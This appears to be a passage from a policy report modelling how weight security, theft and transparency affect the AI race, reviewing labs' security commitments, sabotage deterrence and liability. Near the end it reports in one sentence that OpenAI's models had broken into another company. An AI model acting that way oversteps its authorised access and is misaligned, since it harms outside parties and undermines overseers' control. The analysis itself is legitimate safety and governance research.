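Suppose X's speed is proportional to the computing power it uses. If X uses half of that power for safety, it needs 16 months instead of 8, which just fits within the 17 months it can count on when its model is secure. It also has those 17 months to negotiate with Y and work out how each could check the other's promises. If the model is stolen, X can't be sure of winning even at full speed.

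The argument depends on X planning for the worst case. Under the central estimates, X could spend half its computing power on safety even after a theft and still finish two years before Y. Theft therefore speeds up the race most when the leader knows little about the thief's speed, or when the thief has plenty of chips. If Y had as much computing power as X, it would need only 8 months after the theft to finish, and X's lead would be gone. The gap in chips could also matter less than it seems, because an AI that does most of the research might soon find ways to train its successors with much less computing power.

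The timing of security also matters. Suppose a lab with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, a foreign state steals it, and the government then secures the lab. Thieves can't get the lab's later models, but the lab still has to hurry because the stolen model has sped up its rival's research. Securing the lab a year earlier would have given it a longer lead and a stronger position in any negotiation.

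A lab without good security might have to stop work to install it, which would slow the race. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 makes that more plausible than it once seemed. But a lab in a close race might skip the pause. Even if it didn't, a pause would probably be more useful later, when AI could do much of the safety research.

### Secure weights raise the stakes

If rivals can easily steal the winner's model, winning brings only a short advantage and losing isn't so bad. Securing the model's weights makes the advantage last. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a country that falls behind in a new technology can normally "just steal the tech and catch up", so winning would be crucial only if AI improved extraordinarily fast. That argument is weaker when the technology is hard to steal.

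In the basic model, higher stakes mean a higher *e*. Suppose the technology earns 1 per year for ten years, and two developers split the income equally once both have it. If the loser steals it after one year, the winner gets 5.5 and the loser 4.5. Losing is 18% worse than winning, so *e* is 0.18. If theft is impossible and the loser needs four years to build its own version, the winner gets 7 and the loser 3, so *e* is 0.57. The table shows how *e* affects safety with two developers, a μ of 0.5 and no known capabilities.

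| How the loser gets the technology | *e* | Safety precautions | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals it after 1 year | 0.18 | 1 | 0% |
| Builds it after 2 years | 0.33 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Builds it after 4 years | 0.57 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Never gets it | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

Better security raises the stakes less if the loser can soon build the technology itself. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of an American race to explain what they would do with a lead of a year or two if China then caught up. Anyone who can't answer has little reason to value winning so highly, even if nobody can steal the winner's model.

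This effect seems fairly weak for companies now. The leading labs race even though states could steal their models, perhaps because a state with a stolen copy wouldn't take many of their customers. A government that wants military superiority has more reason to care whether its rival can copy its models.

### A longer lead against higher stakes

When all capabilities are public, the leader's precautions equal Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead. Security therefore makes the race safer if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases *e*.

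In the example above, *e* is 0.57 with strong security and 0.18 with weak security. If a secure leader has a lead of 0.4, its safety precautions are about 0.70. If weak security lets the laggard cut the lead to 0.1, precautions fall to about 0.55 despite the lower stakes. But if theft cuts the lead only to 0.2, the lower stakes outweigh the smaller lead and the leader can take full precautions, so in that case better security makes the race more dangerous.

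The two effects come from thefts at different times. A theft during the race reduces the lead, while the prospect of a theft after the race reduces the stakes. The safest combination would be strong security until someone wins, followed by generous sharing. A windfall clause could have a similar effect without giving the loser the model.

### Does hidden progress make rivals race harder?

Two nuclear powers that can count each other's missiles may feel safer than two that have to guess. Some people apply this reasoning to AI and suggest it might be best if the major powers could all access each other's models. Suppose two equally matched developers each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If both dread that possibility, each invests more to guard against it. Each then sees the other's extra investment, worries more and speeds up again. If they could examine each other's best models,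 they would learn that they were level.

AI models differ from missiles in ways that weaken the comparison. Counting a rival's missiles doesn't give a country any of them, but copying a rival's model gives it a working model that can speed up its own research. Extra missiles also add little once a country has thousands, while a country that doesn't develop a stolen model further may fall behind one that does. And if developers now underestimate how close their rivals are to superintelligence, better information would make them hurry.

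A developer could let its rivals send questions to its best model without giving them the weights. The rivals would have to confirm that the model was the developer's best and that nobody had weakened it for the demonstration. This is difficult, although spies might provide some of the confirmation.

The basic race model gives a more exact answer, which depends on μ. Security against spies hides each developer's capability from its rivals, so it changes a race with public capabilities into one where developers know only their own. The table gives the probability of disaster with five developers and an *e* of 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

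| μ | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 3 | 0% | 17% | 33% |

When μ is 1, hiding capabilities raises the risk from 67% to 72%. When μ is 3, it halves the risk. Private-information races are dangerous because a weak developer may win, which becomes rare as μ grows. Public races are dangerous because the finish may be close, and that remains fairly common. The race is safest when developers don't know their own capability, because a weak developer then doesn't know it has a reason to gamble. But keeping out spies can't stop a developer from knowing its own capability.

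Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to this comparison. They found that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. When information is public, developers compete less if they learn they are far apart, but drastically cut safety if they learn they are close.

Discovering that a race is close is less dangerous when luck helps decide the winner. In a standard formula for contests, a developer whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the decisiveness. A developer with a score advantage of 0.1 wins 88% of the time if *m* is 20, and 62% of the time if *m* is 5. Two developers who know that they are equally capable then each choose precautions of 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, they choose 0.1 if *m* is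 20 and 0.4 if *m* is 5. In the basic model, where the higher score always wins, they would choose zero.

So hiding progress is more likely to help in a decisive race. AI could be such a race if progress depends mainly on computing power, because a developer with more chips would be fairly sure to stay ahead. If progress depends on finding new methods, luck matters more and openness looks better.

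### When firms can watch each other and pause

In all these versions, developers choose their precautions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets two firms change speed at any time, so each can respond to what it sees the other do. They wrote it in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

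Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research can handle, and it rises at a constant speed, *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

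A firm's profits grow at rate α when it races and shrink at rate β when its rival races, with α larger than β. Development itself costs nothing. The firms can race or pace, which means moving along the threshold together at speed *g*.

The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", λ, a single number measuring how dangerous it is to race forever from the threshold. If the danger is the same everywhere above the threshold, λ is the rate at which disasters happen. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20% and *g* is 0.5.

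| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from the threshold isn't |
| λ between the two limits | 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing are equilibria |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Above 15% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing isn't |

The limits come from the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms pace instead of racing, each one's profits grow 5 percentage points more slowly per year, so pacing isn't worthwhile when the danger is lower than that. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up 15 points. When the danger is higher than that, a leader gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

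Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a firm with a small lead can slow down until its rival catches up and then race again. If the rival races throughout, this is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. A difference of only about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

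Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits in the example fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, so a danger of 8% a year now rules out constant racing. Pacing also becomes easier if firms care more about the distant future and the danger grows as they race ahead. But if capability is already far above the threshold, firms lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing.

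In this model, two firms can hold back even when neither leads, as long as each can see the other holding back and would race ahead if the other did. Under the pacing strategy, a leader that isn't too far above the threshold lets its rival catch up, and then both move forward together. In the scenario with X and Y, by contrast, the leader could be careful only because its rival was far behind.

#### The effect of a delay in seeing progress

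Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. A firm's new model brings in profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't exceed the maximum speed, so it never closes the gap.

The delay makes no difference if λ is below the lower limit, where permanent pacing is impossible, or above the upper limit, where pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay is. If λ is between the limits, and the danger stays below the upper limit however far the firms race ahead, pacing is possible only up to a maximum delay. The table gives this maximum for the example with a *g* of 0.5, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a constant danger, with a discount rate of 12% a year.

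| Danger above the threshold | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 4% a year | Pacing is impossible |
| 5.5% | 8.5 months |
| 6% | 17 months |
| 8% | 4.3 years |
| 10% | 7.7 years |
| 15% or more | Any delay |

Hidden progress therefore does the most harm when the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. But these rates of growth are slow for the AI industry. If profits and danger changed ten times as fast, and the discount rate were ten times as high, the delays would be a tenth as long, and the 17 months would become about seven weeks. Labs may well use new models internally for longer than that before releasing them.

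Good security lengthens the delay before rivals notice a lab's progress if it stops the leaks and spying that would otherwise reveal that progress. To address this without weakening security, Fudenberg and Koh propose an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation that tracks a lab's internal models and reports on their capability. They give the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Firms can benefit from committing to such an evaluator in advance, because rivals have less reason to fear a sprint they would notice early.

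Nobody can steal anything in this model, so revealing progress has no downside. In reality, an evaluator would need access to the AI systems, which would make it another insider whom a spy could recruit. Its reports, however, wouldn't have to contain any research secrets.

### Should rival superpowers be able to get in?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the case against very strong defences furthest. They think superpowers will not let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and will spy on its AI projects and sabotage them if necessary. The sabotage could range from quietly spoiling a training run to destroying a data centre with missiles. If every superpower expects this, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

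Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical to defend a data centre against a superpower. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the project during construction. They also think trying would be unwise, because even a rumour of such a heavily defended data centre could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. They suggest agreements not to build such data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited defences against nuclear missiles.

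They still want developers to protect their model weights, but mainly from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They also list insider threats among the hardest problems in information security. In RAND's terms, this protection would probably be around SL3, perhaps with parts of SL4, but not SL5.

It makes sense to treat the two kinds of thief differently because a state that wants to race with a stolen model needs a vast number of chips, while a terrorist group that wants instructions for a biological weapon needs very few. Once the group has the instructions, it no longer needs the model.

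The two kinds of defence are hard to separate in practice. Isolated networks, staff vetting and limits on outgoing data hinder both criminals and state spies. If a state steals a model, terrorists have a second copy to steal, which adds to the risk just as an extra lab does. A spy who can see enough to judge a project's progress may also be able to copy the weights, which would shorten the leader's lead.

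The effect of secrecy on sabotage depends on how suspicious the potential attacker already is. Suppose a state would lose 100 if its rival gained a monopoly and 20 if it attacked to prevent one. If it can't see inside the rival's project and puts the chance of a monopoly at 30%, it attacks, because its expected loss from waiting is 30. If it could see inside, it would attack only in the 30% of cases where the project was a threat. But if it put the chance at 10%, secrecy would prevent sabotage. The state would wait, because its expected loss from waiting would be only 10, whereas if it could see inside, it would attack in the 10% of cases where it found a threat.

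Hendrycks and colleagues don't want states to depend on spying alone. They think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. AI systems could carry these out by examining the code and commands in a data centre and reporting only whether the project was keeping to its limits. If such inspections worked, a superpower could check a rival's project without getting a chance to copy the weights.

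### Guarding the weights without hiding progress

Inspectors and embedded evaluators would let a lab keep its weights secure while its rivals learned roughly how capable its models were. This would preserve the leader's lead and make secret sprints harder. But in a decisive race where skill matters a great deal, rivals who learn that they are evenly matched may cut safety further than if they didn't know.

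Security calms the race most if the thief has enough chips to use a stolen model and the leading lab installs its defences before it has a model that can automate research. The lab must also want to spend the time it gains on safety or negotiation. If it uses a longer lead to build its next model sooner, or to seize power, security has only helped that lab win.

For today's companies, better security would probably calm the race more than speed it up, at least if they also let outsiders measure their progress. These companies already race even though states could steal their models, so the risk of theft doesn't seem to slow them much. Better security is less likely to calm a race between two governments that both see superintelligence as a route to military dominance. Winning is much more valuable to them if nobody can steal the model, and each may see the other's sealed data centre as preparation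 for an attack.

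## What happens when one developer raises security alone?

A developer that raises its security alone slows down and wins less often. It can still end up better off if its rival sees the change, believes it will last and responds by raising its own security.

### A promise the rival believes

This example, calculated for this report, uses the two-developer baseline (μ = 1 and *e* = 1) with no known capabilities. In equilibrium, developers A and B each choose a protection of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.25.

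Now suppose A publicly binds itself to a protection of 0.7 before B chooses. If B's protection is *s*, A wins only if its capability exceeds B's by more than 0.7 − *s*. The chance that one random number between 0 and 1 exceeds another by more than *d* is (1 − *d*)²/2, so A wins with probability (0.3 + *s*)²/2. B's expected payoff is therefore

*s* × (1 − (0.3 + *s*)²/2)

This is highest when *s* is about 0.62. B protects more because A has slowed down. B now wins more often, so it has more to lose from a theft and less need for speed.

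| A's binding promise | B's best reply | A wins | A expects | B expects | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (A chooses 0.5) | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 43% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 12% |

A wins fewer races after its promise, but each win is worth more because a theft is less likely to ruin it. A's best promise here is full protection, even though it then wins only one race in three. B gains more than A from either promise, so each developer would rather the other made the promise.

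The promise has to be binding, because once B has settled on 0.62, A would do best to cut its own protection to about 0.57, raising its expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.31. If B expects this, it protects less too, and both end up back at 0.5. A lab can rewrite a policy in a day but can't as easily undo a secure building or chips that limit outgoing data, so physical measures make the promise more believable.

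B also has to see what A has done. AI Lab Watch points out that a company can't simply demonstrate how secure it is, so its competitors will reasonably worry that it is cutting corners. If B doesn't believe A and stays at 0.5, A wins 32% of the time and expects 0.22, less than if it had promised nothing. To break even, A needs B to match at least 23% of A's increase in protection.

### When rivals follow less

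In the basic example, B raises its protection by about 61% as much as A does, but this share is smaller if losers gain from theft. In the earlier case where a theft gives the loser half the prize and the winner nothing, both developers start at a protection of about 0.67. If A commits to 0.8, B rises only to about 0.72, an increase about 42% as large as A's. A's better protection makes B less likely to profit from a theft after losing, which gives B a new reason to hurry. A's expected payoff rises only from 0.417 to 0.420.

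Adding a third developer has an even stronger effect. With three developers and the original payoffs, each starts at 0.33. If one commits to 0.53, the other two match only about 30% of the increase, because each still has to worry about the other. The best level to promise is now only about 0.44. A developer that promised full protection would win less than 4% of races, and its expected payoff would fall by two thirds.

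When all capabilities are public, promising a level of security can make the race more dangerous. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.3 ahead. If it committed to a security level of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the laggard would overtake it, and the probability of disaster would rise from 70% to about 90% because the careful developer would no longer win.

### Two published models of restraint

A binding promise can also help in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to more caution, and all the firms can end up better off. This result is about safety, but the commitment works in the same way as A's promise.

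Gan reaches a less hopeful conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan starts with the race in which three labs put half their compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%, then compares two changes to it. In one, a single lab slows down alone. In the other, a common rule holds all three labs to the same research share.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe if one lab slows | Catastrophe under a common rule | Share of the rule's benefit achieved alone |
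|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Most of the benefit in the last row comes from the restrained lab itself. Under Gan's formula, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 61% even if the rivals kept racing at full speed. Their response lowers it by about 4 more points.

The cautious lab also ends up worse off. Its rivals finish the takeoff period in about 20 months, while it needs 69, so its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. Each rival's expected payoff more than doubles, while the cautious lab's falls by about a fifth, so a lab that cared only about its own payoff wouldn't make such a promise. These figures come from putting the research shares into Gan's formulas.

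Rivals don't always slow down when one lab shows a little restraint. They become more likely to win and have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But if a rival's chance of winning is below a half, it also gains more from each extra month of head start as that chance rises, which is a reason to speed up. Gan found that the reason for caution is stronger only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the business a lab keeps when it loses, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs, this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold is 3 with three labs and 8 with four.

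The two papers are compatible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that a commitment by one lab can be better than none, while Gan compares one lab's restraint with a rule for everyone. In the two-developer example, A's promise of 0.7 achieves nearly 80% of what a common rule of 0.7 would, because B follows A closely. With three developers, a promise of 0.53 achieves about 45% of what the same rule would. A promise by one lab is therefore most useful when that lab has only one serious rival, and frontier labs now have more than one.

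### What the developers have promised

**Anthropic** has changed its promises the most. Its original policy was to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the 2025 version, which AI Lab Watch quotes, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

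On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which it started using the same month. Among insiders, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the weapons threats it had in mind involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the few employees who might be able to steal a model didn't add much risk.

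AI Lab Watch finds the exception dubious. It probably covers many people, and an outsider who can hack one of them gets the same access. The blog presumes that Anthropic made the change at the last minute because it had to meet the standard and couldn't.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, separating what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security of roughly SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's own plans are to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, fund ambitious research on defending against the best-resourced attackers, and use AI to search records of its internal work for threats, including insiders.

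Some of Anthropic's remaining commitments depend explicitly on its position in the race:

- If it has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay development until it can.
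- If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The commitment for when Anthropic leads is close to the basic race model with public capabilities, in which the leader uses up its lead on protection but goes no further. Recent leads have been about seven weeks, so this commitment may seldom apply. The commitment to match careful competitors requires evidence about their security that they rarely publish. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it would decide for itself whether to do so.

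In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

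Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Fortune, 2025). The clause limits how far OpenAI can lower its protection, but only relative to the careless developer. If a rival's protection were 0.2, OpenAI could lower its own to 0.25 and still keep a promise to stay above the rival.

OpenAI's security requirements are also hard to compare with anyone else's. AI Lab Watch noted in its review of the 2025 framework that OpenAI didn't specify which attackers its "High" standard should stop, and hadn't yet defined its stricter "Critical" standard.

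**Google DeepMind** relies on recommendations. It added security levels to its framework in February 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) recommends Security Level 2+ (SL2+) for models that could greatly help people who misuse them, SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. SL2+ is SL2 with extra defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It improves on the previous version's recommendation for misuse, which was lower, as Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out.

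Google DeepMind stresses that the whole field must adopt SL4, and that its recommendations have little social value if other developers don't follow them. The company can also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all pass with equally weak security.

### Can race pressure explain these changes?

The documents are good evidence that developers consider their rivals when they decide what to promise about security. They are much weaker evidence of how well each developer protects its models, because a company can exceed its promises or break them. They also don't show what each company spends on security.

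Anthropic gives race pressure as a reason for its 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it was preparing for the pressure rather than reacting to a particular rival. Lost revenue is another explanation. Karnofsky thought defending against states in time would take something like a pause of years, and even a company with no rivals might refuse to give up years of revenue, although it could pause without losing its position.

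Anthropic's narrowing of ASL-3 is harder to explain. The company may have concluded that insider theft mattered less than it had thought. But that argument would have been just as good several months earlier, so the timing supports AI Lab Watch's view that Anthropic was about to miss its own standard. Even if that view is right, the documents don't show whether Anthropic was avoiding a delay because competitors were close or because it wanted to start selling the model.

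One developer's strong security protects society very little if thieves can take an equally capable model from another developer. Even a lab that didn't care about winning the race could therefore accept Google DeepMind's argument about the rest of the field and refuse to be the only one paying for SL4. Google DeepMind also weighs security against what it calls "costs to innovation". For models that could help with cyberattacks, it thinks automated defences and social adaptation make security above level 2+ unnecessary, and this judgement doesn't depend on what competitors do.

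OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the best public example of a leading developer acting alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety, and that its framework committed it to pausing once a model reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI acted on only preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level, then confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). So a voluntary commitment can influence a company even in a close race.

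Anthropic did not announce a matching pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. This is only weak evidence that rivals don't follow, because OpenAI hadn't made a lasting promise and Anthropic had stated its position first. The slowdown doesn't seem to have set OpenAI back much, since Astra was about level with Anthropic's best model in September.

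OpenAI also had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to Anthropic's response. Its models had just broken into another company. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. The record fits all these explanations, so we can't tell from it how much more any of these companies would protect its models without rivals.

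### Reasons to spend that lie outside the race

A developer with its own reasons to fear theft doesn't need to make a promise. Suppose that in the two-developer example, A alone has to pay damages worth half the prize if it wins and a theft then ruins its project. Using the same method as before, A chooses a protection of about 0.78. B, which owes nothing, raises its own to about 0.67, and the probability of disaster falls from 50% to 28%. A's expected payoff even rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.27, because B has become more cautious. This works only if B knows about the liability, but B doesn't have to trust A.

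**Customers** may leave a developer that can't keep their data safe. This gives the developer a strong reason to protect customer records and keep the service running, but a weaker reason to protect model weights, since theft of the weights may not harm any customer. Trout (2025) similarly argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces already encourage firms to prevent small accidents and those involving their products, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm people outside the market.

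**Liability** could fill part of that gap, but only up to what a developer can afford to pay. In the earlier example, where a theft costs the lab 100 and outsiders 900, the lab spends 18 on security if it counts only its own loss and 51 if it counts both losses. If courts made it pay for all the damage but it had only 300 to lose, it would spend about 34. Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Trout also lists optimistic founders and the race for market share among the reasons that AI developers may take too little care.

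**Insurance** can raise or lower spending. If an insurer covers the full loss of 1,000 and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, the lab again does best to spend 51, because better security lowers its premium. If the premium is the same regardless of the lab's security, the lab has no financial reason to spend anything, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can limit this by inspecting security, making the lab bear part of each loss, and refusing claims after gross negligence.

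A judgment-proof lab also has little reason to buy full cover, since it wouldn't have to pay the whole loss. Trout thinks insurance would work best if one specialised insurer covered catastrophic risks for a few major developers, but that this is unlikely unless governments require it. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

**Government contracts** can reward security directly. AI Lab Watch expects a company that adopted SL5 alone to become less competitive, unless perhaps it becomes the US government's favoured partner. The contract might not have to be large. In the two-developer example, A loses about 0.026 by raising its protection from 0.5 to 0.7 if B doesn't respond, so a contract worth 3% of the prize would more than cover the loss. But SL5 could slow a developer enough to lose it far more than that, and a government can buy from a less secure developer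 if it wants the best model.

Law has already affected what developers publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a governance framework explaining how its safety and security practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Five leading companies updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the institute judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The law has probably led to more documentation, but it is less clear how much it has added to security.

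**Leaders' own values** also matter. In the liability example, a leader who cared about outsiders as much as about the company would spend 51 even without the threat of liability. But values are hard to judge from public statements. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita notes in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, so calling for rules doesn't necessarily show concern for outsiders. A leader who sincerely fears a catastrophe may pause to improve security, or may keep going so that less careful developers don't set the pace, as Anthropic argues in its policy.
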